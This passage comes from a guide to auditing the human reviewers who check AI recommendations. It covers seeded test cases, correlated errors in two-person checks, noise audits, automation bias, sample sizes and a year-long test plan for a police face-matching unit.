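Shared mistakes also weaken two-person checks. Suppose two reviewers each approve 20% of wrong matches, and police act only if both approve. If their misses are independent, both approve 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the wrong matches. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

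0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%.

The pair still lets through fewer errors than one reviewer, but three times as many as two independent reviewers would. It also rejects more correct matches than one reviewer does. If each reviewer rejects 10% of correct matches, at least one of them rejects 19% when their mistakes are independent, and 14.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

An auditor can test whether reviewers working under the EU's two-person rule judge independently by comparing their joint miss rate on seeded cases with the product of their individual miss rates. Hiding the first reviewer's answer may not be enough, because a second reviewer who receives only approved cases can infer the answer. The unit can avoid this by also sending the second reviewer a random sample of rejected cases.

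Adding reviewers and taking their majority answer can even increase the share of errors missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in sets of images where only one in ten showed one. On average, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate, because most students were wrong about the typical cancerous cell. Similarly, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors, their majority answer misses about 65%.

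### Noise audits

A noise audit measures how much decisions depend on who makes them. The auditor gives the same files to several reviewers, who work alone, and compares their answers. If six of ten caseworkers would stop a payment and four would not, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of caseworkers disagree, or 53%. The auditor averages this percentage over all the files.

The answers also show which caseworkers are stricter overall, and which stop the same number of payments but for different claimants. To test whether a caseworker is consistent from one month to the next, the auditor has to present some of the files again later, preferably with the names changed.

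*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012) makes the same distinction. It examined whether examiners repeat their own decisions and whether other examiners reach the same ones. The researchers had collected the prints under controlled conditions and knew which came from the same finger, so they could study errors as well as inconsistency. Most offices don't know the correct decisions for their old files, so a noise audit there can't show which of two opposite decisions is wrong.

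Reviewers usually know they are taking part in a noise audit and may take more care. A paper file also leaves out whatever a caseworker would have learned by ringing the claimant. Disagreement in a noise audit may therefore be lower or higher than in ordinary work.

### With and without the recommendation

An office can have reviewers record their judgement of each case before and after they see the recommendation. When the correct answer is known, the auditor can count how often the recommendation turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is direct evidence of automation bias, and how often it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

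Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied such changes of mind in ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. When the software disagreed with people, they mostly kept their first answer, whether or not that answer was right. They rejected the software's advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. Treating these averages as one reviewer's rates gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

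Recording a first answer may therefore make reviewers less likely to follow the software's advice, whether it is good or bad. It also takes time, and a hurried reviewer may enter "match" for every case and wait for the software's answer. An auditor can detect this by checking whether first answers are better than chance.

Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the software decide separately, and that a second person who has not seen the software's answer decides if they disagree. They calculated the results by combining answers people had already given. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people were given the software's advice, and the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the software was wrong, this arrangement was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice were. It suits an organisation that wants more correct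 decisions overall, but not one that employs reviewers mainly to catch the software's errors.

The organisation can measure the effect of the recommendation by withholding it in a random sample of cases, as the trials with judges in Wisconsin and Utah did. If reviewers approve 20% of lookalikes without a similarity score and 30% with one, the score makes them worse at rejecting lookalikes, though it may also help them accept true matches.

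The method can make the difference look too small, because reviewers who have used the software for years may have learned to judge cases as it does. People whose cases fall in the sample also lose any benefit of the recommendation. In live facial recognition, an operator who sees two faces already knows that the software has matched them. The auditor can hide the score, or mix in pairs that the software rejected so that seeing a pair no longer suggests a match.

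### Comparing reviewers and checking the unflagged

When an office assigns cases at random, as the courts in the bail studies did, an auditor can compare reviewers by having an expert thoroughly re-examine a random sample of each reviewer's decisions.

Luck affects comparisons between reviewers more than managers tend to expect. Suppose ten equally good reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and an auditor tests each of them on 60 errors. The best will typically appear to miss about 12% and the worst about 28%, so a manager who promoted one and retrained the other would be acting on a difference due to chance.

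None of these methods finds people the software should have flagged but did not. To look for them, an auditor of a benefits office can fully investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. If 10 of 500 contain an error, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 1.1% and 3.6%. Among 50,000 unflagged claims, that range is about 550 to 1,800 claims with errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, suggests why such checks are worthwhile. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 25.

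Random checks burden claimants who have done nothing suspicious, so the auditor should use records the office already holds where possible. Random checks hardly work for live facial recognition. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, ten were on the watchlist and the software missed about one of them. Someone would have to examine nearly 100,000 faces to find that person. Sending volunteers past the cameras, as Essex Police does, takes much less work and protects everyone else's privacy.

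### How many cases are enough

As with the earlier sample of 60 decided cases, a reviewer who misses none of 60 seeded errors may still have a miss rate of about 5%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the reviewer would have to catch all of about 300 seeded errors. If the reviewer misses 12 of 60, or 20%, the true miss rate is probably between 12% and 32%.

Real errors may be too rare to reach these numbers. Police in Western Australia's trial had nine wrong alerts in 100 deployments, so collecting 60 wrong alerts at that rate would take more than 660 deployments.

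Comparing groups takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 30%, an auditor needs about 290 errors in each group. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the auditor relies on errors that occur naturally, that means about 5,800 recommendations per group.

Differences between ethnic groups are easy to overlook. If an auditor divides 60 wrong matches equally among six groups, a reviewer who catches all ten in one group could still have a true miss rate of 26% for that group. Combining the results of all reviewers helps only if they judge different faces, because even a hundred answers about the same pair of faces provide very little evidence about the group.

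### Wrong answer keys

Some seeded cases have the wrong official answer. Houston's quality staff accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. An auditor should therefore investigate surprising results before blaming the reviewer.

Leaving out cases on which experts disagree would make the answer key more reliable, but it would also make the test easier. When *Beyond accuracy* kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the accuracy of one configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answers had changed. It is better to create cases whose correct answers are known from the start, for example by photographing the same volunteer twice.

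For other tasks, the correct decision is unknowable or depends on a moral choice. In bail cases, nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers can also look for unfair recommendations, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If software ranks fewer women highly because fewer have ten years' experience, a recruiter who approves the ranking has missed an error by some standards but not others.

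### Tests that change the reviewer

People miss fewer errors when errors are more common, so seeded cases can lower the miss rate they are meant to measure. Epping and colleagues demonstrated this with 290 participants on a platform where people compete for prizes by classifying medical images. For every participant, 20% of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. Participants also received test images and were shown the right answer after each one. When 20% of the test images showed a cancerous cell, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. When 50% of the test images showed one, participants missed fewer in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

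If an auditor fills a unit's queue with wrong matches for a week, reviewers may be more alert during that week than afterwards. The unit could keep these seeded cases permanently, as airports do, to keep reviewers alert. If it wants to know how reviewers perform without them, the auditor should add very few and collect results over a longer period.

The timing of test cases within a shift also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a heavy workload began to detect fewer projected items after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2% at first, then more steeply. Testing reviewers only at the start of a shift will therefore make them look more reliable than they are over the whole shift.

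### Keeping tests away from the public

A face match planted as a test could send armed officers after a real person. X-ray systems prevent staff from acting on a test by revealing it as soon as the screener responds. Houston's laboratory searches test fingerprints only against a local database, where staff volunteers have records under false names. It limits these tests to property and non-violent crimes because it does not send prints from those crimes to the state or federal databases. It also uses an internal list to keep DNA from test cases out of the national database. Quality staff tell the police officer whose name they have used, so that a call from an analyst won't confuse the officer.

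Blocking the result on screen may not be enough for live facial recognition, because operators may radio officers before deciding, as some did in London. Such tests belong in an exercise where every officer knows not to stop anyone, even though the operators will then know it is an exercise.

### Fairness to reviewers

Seeding test cases deceives reviewers, and a permanent programme keeps them under surveillance. An employer can remove most of the deception by telling staff that tests take place and what they measure, without saying which cases are tests. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the tests.

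EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. With a consistency of 0.7, luck accounts for 30% of the variation in scores between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a consistency of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects anyone's job. In the last half-year they studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8, and nobody had seen enough to reach 0.9. Penalising individuals on those results would have been unfair, though the airport could still have used them to measure its overall performance.

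Reviewers should be able to see their results and challenge the official answer, since it may be wrong. Test cases should also count towards a reviewer's workload, so that a caseworker who falls behind because 5% of the files are fictional doesn't get a warning about speed.

### A test plan for a face-matching unit

Suppose a police unit runs 24,000 retrospective searches a year. For each search, the software returns its best candidate with a similarity score, and two of the unit's ten reviewers must approve the match before a detective receives it. An auditor could test the unit over a year as follows.

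1. Before the test, the force sets a limit. When the person sought is not in the database, both reviewers should approve a match no more than 5% of the time. The force also decides what it will do if the unit fails, such as withholding matches from detectives until the unit passes a new test.
2. The auditor adds 1,200 seeded searches, equal to 5% of the workload, which is the share Houston aims for. In 600, the image shows a volunteer who is not in the database, so any candidate is wrong and is a lookalike that the unit's own software has chosen. A fingerprint search confirms beforehand that the volunteer has no record under another name. For the other 600, the auditor adds an older photograph of the volunteer to the database under an alias.
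3. The requests arrive through the normal system, on every shift, in the names of detectives who have agreed to this. Approved matches go to a test administrator and never to a detective. The administrator also intercepts any real search that returns a volunteer's alias.
4. Two reviewers judge every seeded case without seeing each other's answer. Second reviewers also receive some real cases that the first reviewer rejected.
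5. The software hides the similarity score in a random half of the seeded cases.
6. All ten reviewers judge the same 40 old files, and do so again six months later, as a noise audit.

A unit exactly at the limit would approve about 30 of the 600 wrong candidates. The auditor passes the unit if it approves 20 or fewer and fails it if it approves 40 or more, since chance would rarely produce a result that far from 30. If the number is in between, the auditor tests further. If each reviewer approves 20% of wrong candidates, a unit whose reviewers err independently would approve about 24 and need more testing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would approve about 72 and fail. The limit is strict, given that the Australian passport office's specialist examiners got 31% of their lists wrong, though they had only 18 seconds to compare eight faces.

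The auditor uses the 600 cases with the volunteer in the database to measure how many correct matches the reviewers reject. Cases where the software fails to propose the volunteer count as software misses and are left out of this calculation. Hiding the score in half the cases leaves about 300 wrong candidates with the score shown and 300 with it hidden, enough to detect a rise in approvals from 20% to 30%.

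Results by ethnic group will be less precise. With six groups of 100 wrong candidates each, a measured rate of 20% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 13% to 29%, so the auditor should publish the range and not rule out small differences between groups. Each reviewer judges about 120 wrong candidates during the year and is the first to see their own results. Reviewers who score poorly get practice and a second test, and no one faces discipline on the first score alone.

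If the unit changes its software, the auditor has to run the volunteers' pictures through the new version and start again, because the old lookalikes were the old software's mistakes.
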